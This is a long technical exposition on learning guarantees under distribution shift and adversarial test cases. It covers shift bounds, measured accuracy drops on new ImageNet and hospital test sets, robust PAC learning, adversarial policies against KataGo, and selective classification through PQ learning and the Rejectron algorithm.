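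### Bounds from 2026

In the agnostic setting, the disagreement bound can be loose even when the test distribution Q equals the training distribution P. Suppose the best conjunction mislabels 15 percent of the mail, and so does the filter. Then Δ_H is zero, and λ, the sum of the best conjunction's errors under P and Q, is 30 percent. Adding the filter's own 15 percent error gives a bound of 45 percent on its error under Q.

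Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the filter's own error from the sum. He defines the shift multiaccuracy error of h as

s = max over g in H of (Pr_Q[h ≠ g] − err_P(g))

The learner can estimate s from labelled data under P and unlabelled data under Q. If g is the best joint classifier, then err_Q(h) is at most Pr_Q[h ≠ g] + err_Q(g), which is at most s + err_P(g) + err_Q(g). So

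err_Q(h) ≤ s + λ

In the example, a classifier with s close to zero gets a bound of about 30 percent instead of 45. To find such a classifier, Stavropoulos suggests training h so that, under P, it disagrees with each candidate g about as rarely as the true labels do. This is a form of multiaccuracy, a weaker relative of multicalibration. If Q differs from P, s can exceed its value under P by as much as the disagreement between h and the candidates grows. The guarantee is useful only if λ is small, which the learner still has to assume. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case and that estimating it generally requires test labels.

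Older bounds measure a change in the labelling rule by comparing the old and new labels of the same input. If the old office never received French mail, its data contain no label for a French advertisement, so the size of the change there is arbitrary. Chen and Xia (2026) address this problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*.

Chen and Xia instead compare each old input with similar new ones. They use optimal transport, which finds the plan for turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, where moving probability farther adds a larger penalty. That total is their measure of covariate shift. The plan also pairs old inputs with new ones, and the average difference between the paired inputs' labels is their measure of concept shift. A small extra penalty makes the pairing unique. The loss under Q can then exceed the loss under P by at most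 a weighted sum of the two measures.

This approach assumes that distance between inputs is meaningful and that neither the model's output nor the loss changes too abruptly. A yes/no filter violates the second condition because its answer jumps at the boundary, so the bound suits models that output probabilities. Even for these models, the multiples in the bound can be large. With cross-entropy, a standard loss, and predictions ranging from 1 to 99 percent, a small change in a prediction can change the loss by a hundred times as much. Measuring the concept shift also requires labelled data from both distributions. An office with enough labels from Q could measure its error there directly, so the method is more useful for explaining why the error rose than for replacing that measurement.

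### Measured drops

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much a very small shift matters. They collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original. For ImageNet they took 10,000 photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform to check them. They then ran existing models, without retraining, on the new images:

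| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Best model, CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| Best original score, ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |

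The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. Chance can't explain it, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. Researchers' years of tuning models on the original test images also seems an unlikely cause. Later models had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning, yet they lost fewer points than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original ImageNet accuracy.

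If the original scores were accurate, we can also use the two simple bounds to estimate the minimum size of the shift. A loss of 12.5 points means that the total variation distance between the old and new labelled images is at least about 0.12. The best CIFAR-10 model's error grew 2.8-fold, so some images must be nearly three times as likely in the new collection as in the old, allowing for sampling error. Two careful attempts to follow the same procedure therefore produced distributions different enough that a guarantee of a few percent error on one would not carry over to the other.

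Differences between hospitals can also make a network perform worse. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to test whether networks trained at one would work at another. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the training hospital.

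Performance can drop within one institution too. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its training images came from a collection covering 9,860 patients seen between February 2020 and February 2021. The network's AUC was 0.76 on test data from that collection, but 0.67 on a second collection, which covered 5,893 patients from the same institution and ran until January 2022. Since guessing gives 0.5, the network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. We can't tell from these two figures whether the images changed or the relation between image and diagnosis did.

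### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

In Recht and colleagues' tests, a model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the new one well. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 points. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations of this kind under many other shifts, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs. The pattern held across model designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training, and was more precise than existing theory would suggest.

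When the pattern holds, making a model more accurate on P will probably make it more accurate on Q. But its error under Q may still be much higher than its error under P, as it was for every ImageNet model in the table. Locating the line also requires labeled data from Q.

Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a collection of tissue slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative, so that the models with the best accuracy on P have the worst on Q. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features that a model can rely on, are enough to cause this.

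*Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of performance under shift when models train on uncurated text embeddings (numerical representations of text). *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined shifts in which the relation between a case's source and its label changes, as when one hospital supplies most of the positive cases in training but not after deployment. Over five training runs with different random seeds, a model's accuracy on its worst group in the original data did not strongly predict its worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

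Other methods try to estimate accuracy under Q from unlabelled data, usually from how confident the model is. *ALSA* (2025) compared seven of them, including two versions of its own method. Their average errors ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues collected, from 0.6 to 8.7 on another new CIFAR-10 test set, and from 2.3 to 7.6 on artificially corrupted images. A different method was best each time. The version of ALSA with an average error of 0.6 points on the second set was off by 5.1 points on the corrupted images, so a method's accuracy on one shift is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

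The measured distance between inputs doesn't always predict the error well either. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) tested BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on whether one sentence follows from another, using several genres of text. As the genres became less similar, the error rose steadily for government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, but for travel writing it fluctuated within a narrow range.

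Plaut cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in many settings. Measuring this drop requires test cases from both the training distribution P and the shifted distribution Q, but Plaut notes that developers don't publish the training data for most large language models.

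## What happens when someone chooses the test cases?

Spammers have a reason to look for messages that the office's filter mislabels, and the guarantee doesn't protect against a spammer who finds even one. Suppose the filter's error under the training distribution P is 0.0001, and let x be a row of answers that it mislabels. If a spammer sends only messages with that row, x has probability 1 under the test distribution Q, so err_Q(h) = 1. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary can do this to any classifier with a findable error, even if the true rule belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension.

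This is consistent with the density-ratio bound. The filter's mistakes have a total probability of 0.0001 under P, and x is one of them, so x is at least 10,000 times as likely under Q as under P. Multiplying the error of 0.0001 by that ratio gives at least 100 percent, so the bound allows the filter to be wrong on every case drawn from Q.

Blocking exact copies of the message would not help much. The filter's only input is twenty yes/no answers, so the spammer can keep rewording the message without changing them.

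### The cost of finding an error

Someone who draws cases at random from P and knows their correct labels needs 1/err_P(h) draws, on average, to find a mistake. An error of 1 percent takes 100 draws, and an error of 0.01 percent takes 10,000. At the lower error rate, a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake takes about 30,000 draws. The office needs about 250,000 labelled messages to guarantee an error that low.

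The spammer has an advantage over a random searcher because he sends only spam. If 30 percent of the mail is spam and the filter's only mistakes are spam messages that it lets through, he needs about 3,000 tries instead of 10,000.

The spammer can do much better by varying a single message. The elimination algorithm returns a list that contains every condition of the true rule and perhaps some superfluous ones. He takes a message that the filter blocks and changes one attribute at a time, checking whether it gets through. When he changes an attribute that appears only in a superfluous condition, the message is still spam but the filter lets it through. If the list has any superfluous conditions, he finds one within twenty tries, however small the error is.

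In the Montreal example, a spammer can get past the filter by translating the message into French, although random draws from the old office's mail would never have included a French message. A spammer who can read the filter's list doesn't need trial and error, because he can see that "is in English" has nothing to do with spam.

### When someone chooses the classifier instead

A similar problem arises when the test set stays the same and someone picks a classifier to suit it. Choosing the best of a thousand filters on 10,000 test messages widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 2.2 points, but that calculation assumed the office fixed all thousand filters before seeing any scores. The scores can be far more misleading if the office uses them to develop the next classifier.

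Suppose coin tosses decide the correct labels of the 10,000 messages, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50 percent. Someone submits 1,000 classifiers that answer at random and learns their scores. The best will score about 51.6 percent. A higher score is possible if he reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 percent and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. After the reversals, the classifiers average about 0.4 points above 50 percent on the test messages. Combining these small advantages gives the vote a score of about 60 percent, although it is still right only half the time on new messages.

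The union bound covers this case if we count every classifier that could have resulted. Each score determines whether to reverse one voter, so there are 2^1000 possible votes. With |H| = 2^1000, the margin is about 19 points, which is wide enough to include the false gain of 10. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such an effect after years of reuse of the ImageNet test set, but the researchers were trying to build good classifiers rather than deliberately exploit the scores.

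### Cases altered within a limit

No guarantee can hold for a classifier that must always answer if the attacker can submit anything. Researchers have therefore studied attackers with limited power. In robust PAC learning, the training examples are ordinary draws from P. A test case x also comes from P, but the attacker may then replace it with any z from a set U(x) of permitted alterations. This set might contain all messages that differ from x in at most one answer, or all images whose pixels differ from those of x by a small amount. The robust error of a classifier is the probability that the attacker can make it fail:

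robust error = Pr_{x∼P}[h(z) is wrong for some z in U(x)]

There are two definitions of when the prediction h(z) on an altered input z is wrong. In the original-label definition, it is wrong if it differs from f(x), the correct label before the alteration. In the true-label definition, it is wrong if it differs from f(z), the correct label of the altered input. The definitions agree if the permitted alterations never change the correct label, as with tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus. Gourdeau notes that this assumption is less safe for handwritten digits, because a small change could turn some of them into an eight.

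The two definitions give very different results for the spam filter. Let the true rule f be "contains a link and the sender is not in the address book", and let the attacker change one answer. He can turn any spam message into a legitimate one by removing the link. Under the original-label definition, the correct label is still "spam", so f fails on every spam message. It also fails on legitimate messages that meet exactly one of the two conditions. A filter that labels every message legitimate fails only on spam, so its robust error is no higher than that of f. Under the true-label definition, f has zero robust error.

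In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prefer the true-label definition when altering a test case can change its correct label. Gourdeau thinks the choice of definition depends on the problem and the kind of guarantee one wants.

### Results for the original label

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, asked how much more data a learner needs when it faces such an attacker. They replaced each classifier h with a corrupted version. If h gives every input in U(x) the same label, the corrupted version gives x that label. Otherwise, it returns a special output that always counts as wrong. Learning a classifier that withstands the attacker is then the same as learning a corrupted classifier when there is no attacker. The number of examples needed depends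 on the VC dimension of the corrupted class, which they call the adversarial VC dimension.

In the earlier example with suspicion scores, the true cut-off is 0.5. If the attacker can shift a score by up to 0.05, they can make this cut-off misclassify any case that scores between 0.45 and 0.55. Its robust error is therefore 10 percent, and no other cut-off has a lower one.

Halfspaces extend this kind of rule to many measurements. With n measurements per input, their VC dimension is n + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that their adversarial VC dimension is also n + 1 if the attacker can move an input up to a fixed distance. The usual upper bound on the number of examples therefore stays the same. However, as in the agnostic setting, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best halfspace under attack, which may itself have a large robust error, like the cut-off at 0.5. Cullina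 and colleagues also constructed classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that even a VC dimension of 1 isn't enough if the learner has to choose its classifier from the class. Their construction works roughly as follows:

1. Take 300 legitimate messages whose sets of permitted alterations don't overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 correctly.
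2. Give each classifier flaws near 100 of the messages. A flaw is an altered version of a message that this classifier, and no other, labels as spam. Include one classifier for every possible choice of 100 messages. Because no two classifiers share a flaw, the VC dimension is at most 1.
3. Let P be uniform over 200 of the messages. The classifier whose flaws are all near the other 100 has a robust error of zero.
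4. Give the learner 100 examples. It can avoid classifiers with flaws near the messages it has seen, but any classifier it picks must then have its 100 flaws among the remaining messages. At least half of those belong to P, and the learner can't tell which. On average, at least 50 flaws are near messages from P, for a robust error of at least 25 percent.

A learner that may output a classifier from outside the class can label everything legitimate, which is never wrong here. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every sample size into a single class that no learner restricted to the class can learn robustly, even with unlimited data. They also proved that a learner without this restriction can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, for any set of permitted alterations. The number of examples it needs can be exponential in the VC dimension.

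### Results for the true label

Under the true-label definition, a filter with a small ordinary error can have a large robust error. The earlier filter sets its cut-off at 0.508 when the true one is 0.5, and its ordinary error is 0.8 percent. An attacker who can shift scores by 0.05 can move any message with a score between 0.45 and 0.558 into the gap between the two cut-offs, so the robust error is 10.8 percent. More data narrows the gap, but the robust error stays above 10 percent unless the learner finds the cut-off exactly.

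Gourdeau proved that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable in this sense if P can be any distribution and the attacker can change a single yes/no answer. For example, the old office's mail was all in English, so the filter could make no mistakes under P and still fail on every spam message that the attacker translates into French.

Such a distribution is unusual, and Gourdeau also studied the uniform distribution, in which every attribute is "yes" half the time. She proved that even for conjunctions with only "yes" conditions, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of answers the attacker can change.

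Suppose that messages have forty attributes and are spam only if a particular twenty are all "yes". About one message in a million is spam, so a learner will probably see none and be unable to tell which twenty attributes matter. A filter that calls everything legitimate has an ordinary error of about one in a million. But 59 percent of messages have a "yes" for at least ten of the twenty attributes, and an attacker who can change ten attributes can turn any of these messages into spam that the filter accepts.

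Gourdeau also found ways around these negative results. Some simple classes are learnable if similar inputs have similar probabilities and the attacker can change only about log n of the n answers. Another way is to give the learner an oracle that, for each training example, either confirms that the classifier is right about every input within some distance or returns one it gets wrong. Several classes become learnable for every P if that distance equals the attacker's limit, but if it is shorter, robust learning is still impossible for a wide variety of classes.

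Diochnos and colleagues proved that halfspaces, which needed no extra data in Cullina and colleagues' setting, can need exponentially many examples under the true-label definition. They argue that a learner with fewer examples still has some ordinary error, and that in many high-dimensional distributions nearly every input lies close to any region that isn't extremely improbable.

The normal distribution shows how strong this effect is. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input is then about 100 units from the origin. If a classifier is wrong on a region with probability 1 percent, at least 99 percent of inputs lie within 4.7 units of that region, so an attacker who can move inputs that far can raise the error from 1 percent to at least 99 percent. To keep the robust error below 1 percent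 against moves of 10 units, the classifier would need an ordinary error below about 10^−34. The number of training examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the error, so nobody could collect enough.

The two results for halfspaces are compatible because they concern different goals. Cullina and colleagues' learner only has to come close to the best halfspace, whereas Diochnos and colleagues require a low robust error. Diochnos and colleagues argue that coming close to the best can become a trivial goal. If the attacker has enough freedom, even the best classifier may fail almost always under the original-label definition, and then any output is close to the best.

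### What the limits leave out

Robust error is still an average over P, because the attacker alters cases drawn from P and doesn't choose which ones arrive. A filter with a robust error of 1 percent may be wrong about an unaltered row that makes up 0.01 percent of the mail, and a spammer who sends only that row gets every message through.

Attackers also make changes that no reasonable limit would cover. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Yuan and others' 2019 study of explicit images that evade online filters. The people who posted them used conspicuous distortions, such as a large colored rectangle over part of the picture, whereas most research on robustness considers imperceptible changes. Likewise, a spammer can write a new message from scratch rather than stay close to an old one.

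Removing the limit altogether isn't a solution. If U(x) contains every input, the true-label robust error is 1 for any classifier that is wrong on even one input. Under the original-label definition, the best classifier gives every input the same answer. Some learners can withstand arbitrary test cases, but only by declining to answer some of them.

### Examiners who choose hard cases

Examiners sometimes have good reason to choose questions that models get wrong, because a test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they answer almost everything on it correctly. Phan and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They first tried each question on leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. The remaining questions then went through several stages of review.

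Early model scores were low. *ReThinker* (2026) lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 at under 10 percent, and Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 25 percent on the 2,158 text-only questions. The best score can only have risen since.

To see what a score on such a test measures, suppose that candidate questions come from P and that examiners keep only those that a reference model r gets wrong. Model r then scores zero on the filtered test, however good it is. For any other model h,

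error on the filtered test = Pr_P[h and r are both wrong] / err_P(r)

If r is wrong on 10 percent of the candidates and both models are wrong on 5 percent, h gets half of the filtered test wrong. Its error under P could still be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, because the examiners discarded every question that r answered correctly, and h could have answered all of those correctly or none of them.

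The score also depends on how many of its mistakes h shares with r. Suppose two models are each wrong on 6 percent of the candidates. A model that shares all of its mistakes with r would get 60 percent of the filtered test wrong, while one that shares none would get everything right. The filtered test is therefore unfair to the model that examiners used as the filter when they compare it with other models.

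Filtering also concentrates faulty questions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and r fails those 10 and 90 others. Wrong keys then make up 1 percent of the candidates but 10 percent of the filtered test, which is one reason reviewers need to check the questions that remain.

A low score doesn't refute a PAC guarantee, because the filtered questions don't follow P. A model could fail every question on the test and still have an error of only 1 percent under P, like the filter that discards all overseas mail. Evidence against the guarantee would have to come from independent draws from P. The filtered score is still useful for finding what models can't yet do and tracking their progress on those questions.

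### Adversarial play against Go programs

Researchers have measured how much effort it takes to find a repeatable failure in programs that play the board game Go. Their main target, KataGo, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself, and it explores possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it explores. In ordinary play it is stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and beat it 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of winning consistently with that handicap.

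Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The training used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough moves to play at a superhuman level, but it loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it.

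KataGo learned from positions that arise in its games against itself, while the adversary steers games towards positions that KataGo handles badly. This resembles the PAC setting with chosen test cases, but KataGo has no PAC guarantee, the positions in a game are not independent draws, a move has no simple correct label, and a win rate is not an error rate.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each:

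| Defense | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
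| The same nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds | The same separately trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

As the first defense, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions based on the ring attack, beginning in December 2022. The share was 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary but lost to new ones. One used the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This attack took only 6 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

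For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The defender soon won more than 95 percent of games against each attacker it trained on. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defender, still won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defense gave some protection when the program explored more.

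Tseng and colleagues used the third defense to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring points on the board. They trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly, but a ring attack beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program faces only an opponent with the same habits. The peer-reviewed 2025 version of their paper also reports that none of the defenses withstood adversaries trained against them.

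Human experts can carry out several of these attacks by hand. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing absurdly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. The report gives no test results for this claim.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. Finding enough different attacks is difficult. When they alternated between training attackers and defenders, the attackers took 18 times as much computing power. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer wrote that the number of possible ring positions is combinatorially large, and that an adversary gains little by finding another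 once it has one that works.

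## Can a learner recognise the cases its guarantee does not cover?

A spammer who finds one message that the office's filter mislabels can send it repeatedly, and a filter that must always answer has no defense. The office could let the filter pass some messages to a person. A classifier that may decline to answer on some inputs is called a selective classifier. The idea goes back to Chi-Keung Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Most later theory assumed that test cases come from the training distribution P. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody had a guarantee for arbitrary test distributions before their 2020 paper, even for classes as simple as intervals.

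### Answering only when certain

The most cautious policy is to answer only when every classifier in H that fits the training data gives the same label. In the realizable setting, the true rule f is one of those classifiers, so a unanimous answer is correct under any test distribution Q.

Suppose the all-English mail that filter h learned from was varied enough that the only other conjunction that fits it is the true rule f, which doesn't require spam to be in English. h and f agree on all English mail and on most French mail. They disagree only on French messages that contain a link and come from a stranger, so the cautious filter would decline only those.

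In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues use this principle to certify individual predictions. When an attacker can alter messages, one version of the certificate comes with a radius. The label is correct for the original message as long as the attacker moved it by less than that distance. They prove that no learner can certify more than this, because where two classifiers that fit the data disagree, either could be the true rule. The certificate applies to a single message, which a PAC guarantee never does, but it guarantees nothing if f isn't in H. They also bound how much of a shifted test distribution the certificates cover in some well-behaved cases, such as halfspaces when the training and test distributions both belong to a family that includes the normal distribution.

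A learner that must never be wrong may have to decline to answer a huge number of times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys a model in which such a learner receives messages one at a time. Whenever it declines, it learns the correct label, which eliminates at least one classifier. It therefore declines at most |H| − 1 times, but for the office's conjunctions that limit is 3.5 billion.

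Some problems really do need refusals on a large scale. Suppose exactly one of the million or so rows of answers is spam. A learner that must be certain may have to decline on nearly every row before it finds the right one, while a learner that always answers "legitimate" makes a single mistake. Allowing a few mistakes helps enormously. If the learner sees every label and may make k mistakes, a method in Balsubramani's survey declines at most

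(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

times. For the conjunctions, this is about 118,000 refusals with one mistake and 405 with four.

### Why the learner has to see the test cases

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their approach with intervals. Suppose a message is spam when its length falls between two unknown values. The cautious policy works well if the training sample includes some spam. Any message whose length is between those of the shortest and longest spam in the sample must be spam, and any message beyond the nearest legitimate length on either side must be legitimate. The learner is uncertain only in the two gaps between these regions. No training example fell in either gap, so messages drawn from P probably rarely fall there, and the learner can decline to classify those that do.

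The policy of declining whenever the training data don't settle the label fails if the sample contains no spam. With 10,000 legitimate messages of different lengths, the spam interval could lie in any of the 10,001 gaps between or beyond those lengths, so the label of every new length is uncertain. Kalai and Kanade note that the learner may then decline every test case, even when Q = P.

Answering "legitimate" everywhere would be nearly perfect on the old mail. But all of Q's messages might fall in the one gap that contains the spam, and then every answer would be wrong. A learner that must choose in advance where to refuse can't prevent this. To handle most of the old mail, it must answer in most of the gaps, and it has no information about which one the new mail will fill.

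The learner can use unlabelled test messages to find where the new mail is concentrated. It can decline to answer in every gap that contains more than k test messages and answer "legitimate" elsewhere. The whole spam interval lies in one gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test messages. With 10,000 test messages and k = 100, its error is at most 1 percent. At most 99 gaps can hold more than 100 messages each. An average gap has a probability of about 0.01 percent under P, so the learner declines to answer on about 1 percent of the old kind of mail, or about 5.6 percent if those 99 gaps are the widest.

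This requires the office to have a batch of new mail before it decides what to decline. Goldwasser and colleagues note that some systems already work in batches and that refusals can be useful even after the fact. A website might classify uploaded images immediately, then rerun the analysis every night and send the declined ones to an inspector. Similarly, a hospital could be alerted to a new disease by a cluster of declined lung scans, even after the scans had been read.

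### PQ learning

PQ learning turns this approach into a definition. The learner receives n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled cases from Q, and returns a classifier h together with a set S of inputs on which to use it. For every P, every Q and every f in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result must satisfy

Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

The first probability is the refusal rate on P, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on Q.

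The definition limits refusals on P, even though the office will use the filter on Q, because no limit on Q could hold for every Q. If all the new mail is of a kind the office has never received, declining all of it may be the only safe choice. Without any limit, a learner could meet the definition by never answering. The limit on P prevents this, since the learner must still handle nearly all mail of the old kind.

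A limit on refusals under P also limits refusals under Q. The refusal rate on Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV(P, Q). If a filter declines 1 percent of the old mail and the distance is 0.3, it declines at most 31 percent of the new mail. The filter also can't decline much familiar mail. If it declines 1 percent of the old mail, the declined messages that are at most five times as likely under Q as under P make up at most 5 percent of the new mail.

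The error rate in the definition is a share of all test cases, including those the learner declines. A filter that declines 95 percent of the new mail and misclassifies another 1 percent has an error rate of 1 percent by this measure, but one in five of its answers is wrong.

A PQ learner can also handle several distributions at once. If the office expects mail from k different firms, it can mix unlabelled messages from each firm with some of its own, in equal shares, and run the learner on the mixture. Each source then makes up 1/(k + 1) of the mixture, so if the filter's error on the whole mixture is at most ε/(k + 1), its error on any one firm's mail, or on the office's own, is at most ε.

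### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' PQ learner, Rejectron, extends the interval method to any class of finite VC dimension. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h in H that fits all the labelled cases.
2. Among the classifiers in H that agree with h on every training case, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test cases not yet declined. Call it c.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test cases, decline every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
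4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

In the Montreal example, the true rule f agrees with the filter h on all the old mail and disagrees on the 30 percent of new mail that is French spam. Rejectron therefore declines French messages that contain a link and come from a stranger. It stops after one round because no other conjunction fits the old mail. It still answers correctly for the rest of the French mail and declines none of the old mail. If the true rule had been the stricter f′, the refusals would have been unnecessary, but the office has no data that could show this.

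Errors are limited because f fits the training data and is therefore always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test cases, f would disagree with it on those cases, and the algorithm could not stop. When the algorithm does stop, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test sample. This holds even if the algorithm never finds f.

The limit on refusals depends on the number of rounds. Each round declines more than a fraction ε of the test cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never declines a training case, because every c agrees with h on all of them. The declined region therefore contains none of the n training cases, and h and fewer than 1/ε other classifiers determine it. There are few enough possible regions for an argument like the one for ordinary PAC learning to apply. With high probability, every such region containing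 no training cases has probability at most about d/(εn) under P, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Any program that minimizes errors on labelled data can carry out step 2. The office builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training message, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each remaining test message, with the opposite of h's label. Getting one training message wrong counts as n + 1 mistakes, more than getting every test message wrong. The classifier with the fewest mistakes will therefore agree with h on the training messages and disagree with it on as many test messages as possible.

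Rejectron also works against a spammer who knows everything about it, including h and the training data, and can replace any number of messages in the next batch. If he fills the batch with copies of one message that h mislabels, f disagrees with h on every copy, so the algorithm can't stop until it has declined them or they make up no more than a fraction ε of the batch. The guarantee again limits both the errors on the altered batch and the refusals among the original messages. A smaller number of copies can still get through. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this version of the theorem allows errors on up to 7.6 percent of the batch.

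### How much data it needs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron has an error on Q of at most 2ε* and a refusal rate on P of at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For intervals, d = 2. With δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.13 for n = 10,000 and 0.015 for n = 1,000,000. The last column below gives the error that Blumer and colleagues' bound guarantees for an ordinary learner when Q = P:

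| Training cases (and test cases) | Error on Q | Refusals on P | Ordinary bound, Q = P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.025% |

A hundred times as much data makes the ordinary bound about sixty times smaller, but Rejectron's bound only about nine times smaller. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the ordinary bound is proportional to d/n and Rejectron's to √(d/n). The office can lower the limit on errors by accepting more refusals, or lower the limit on refusals by accepting more errors, but the product of the two limits stays at about d/n.

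No other algorithm can improve much on this rate for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d, and a pair of distributions P and Q, for which every learner's errors and refusals add up to at least a constant times √(d/n) on average. This bound holds even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled test cases.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose n = 10,000, and P includes 100 rare messages, each with a probability of 0.01 percent. At most one of them is spam. Under Q, all the mail consists of these 100 messages, each equally likely. About 37 of them will be missing from the training sample. If the sample contains no spam, the learner can either decline to classify those 37, which make up 0.37 percent of the mail under P, or call them legitimate and risk being wrong about 1 percent of the mail under Q. In ordinary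 learning, where the test mail also comes from P, the same mistake would affect only 0.01 percent of the mail.

With a hundred times as much data, the worst case has 1,000 rare messages with a probability of 0.0001 percent each. The learner then declines 0.037 percent of the mail under P because of the missing ones, and a mistake affects 0.1 percent of the mail under Q. Both percentages are only ten times smaller than before, although the error caused by the mistake in ordinary learning has fallen a hundredfold.

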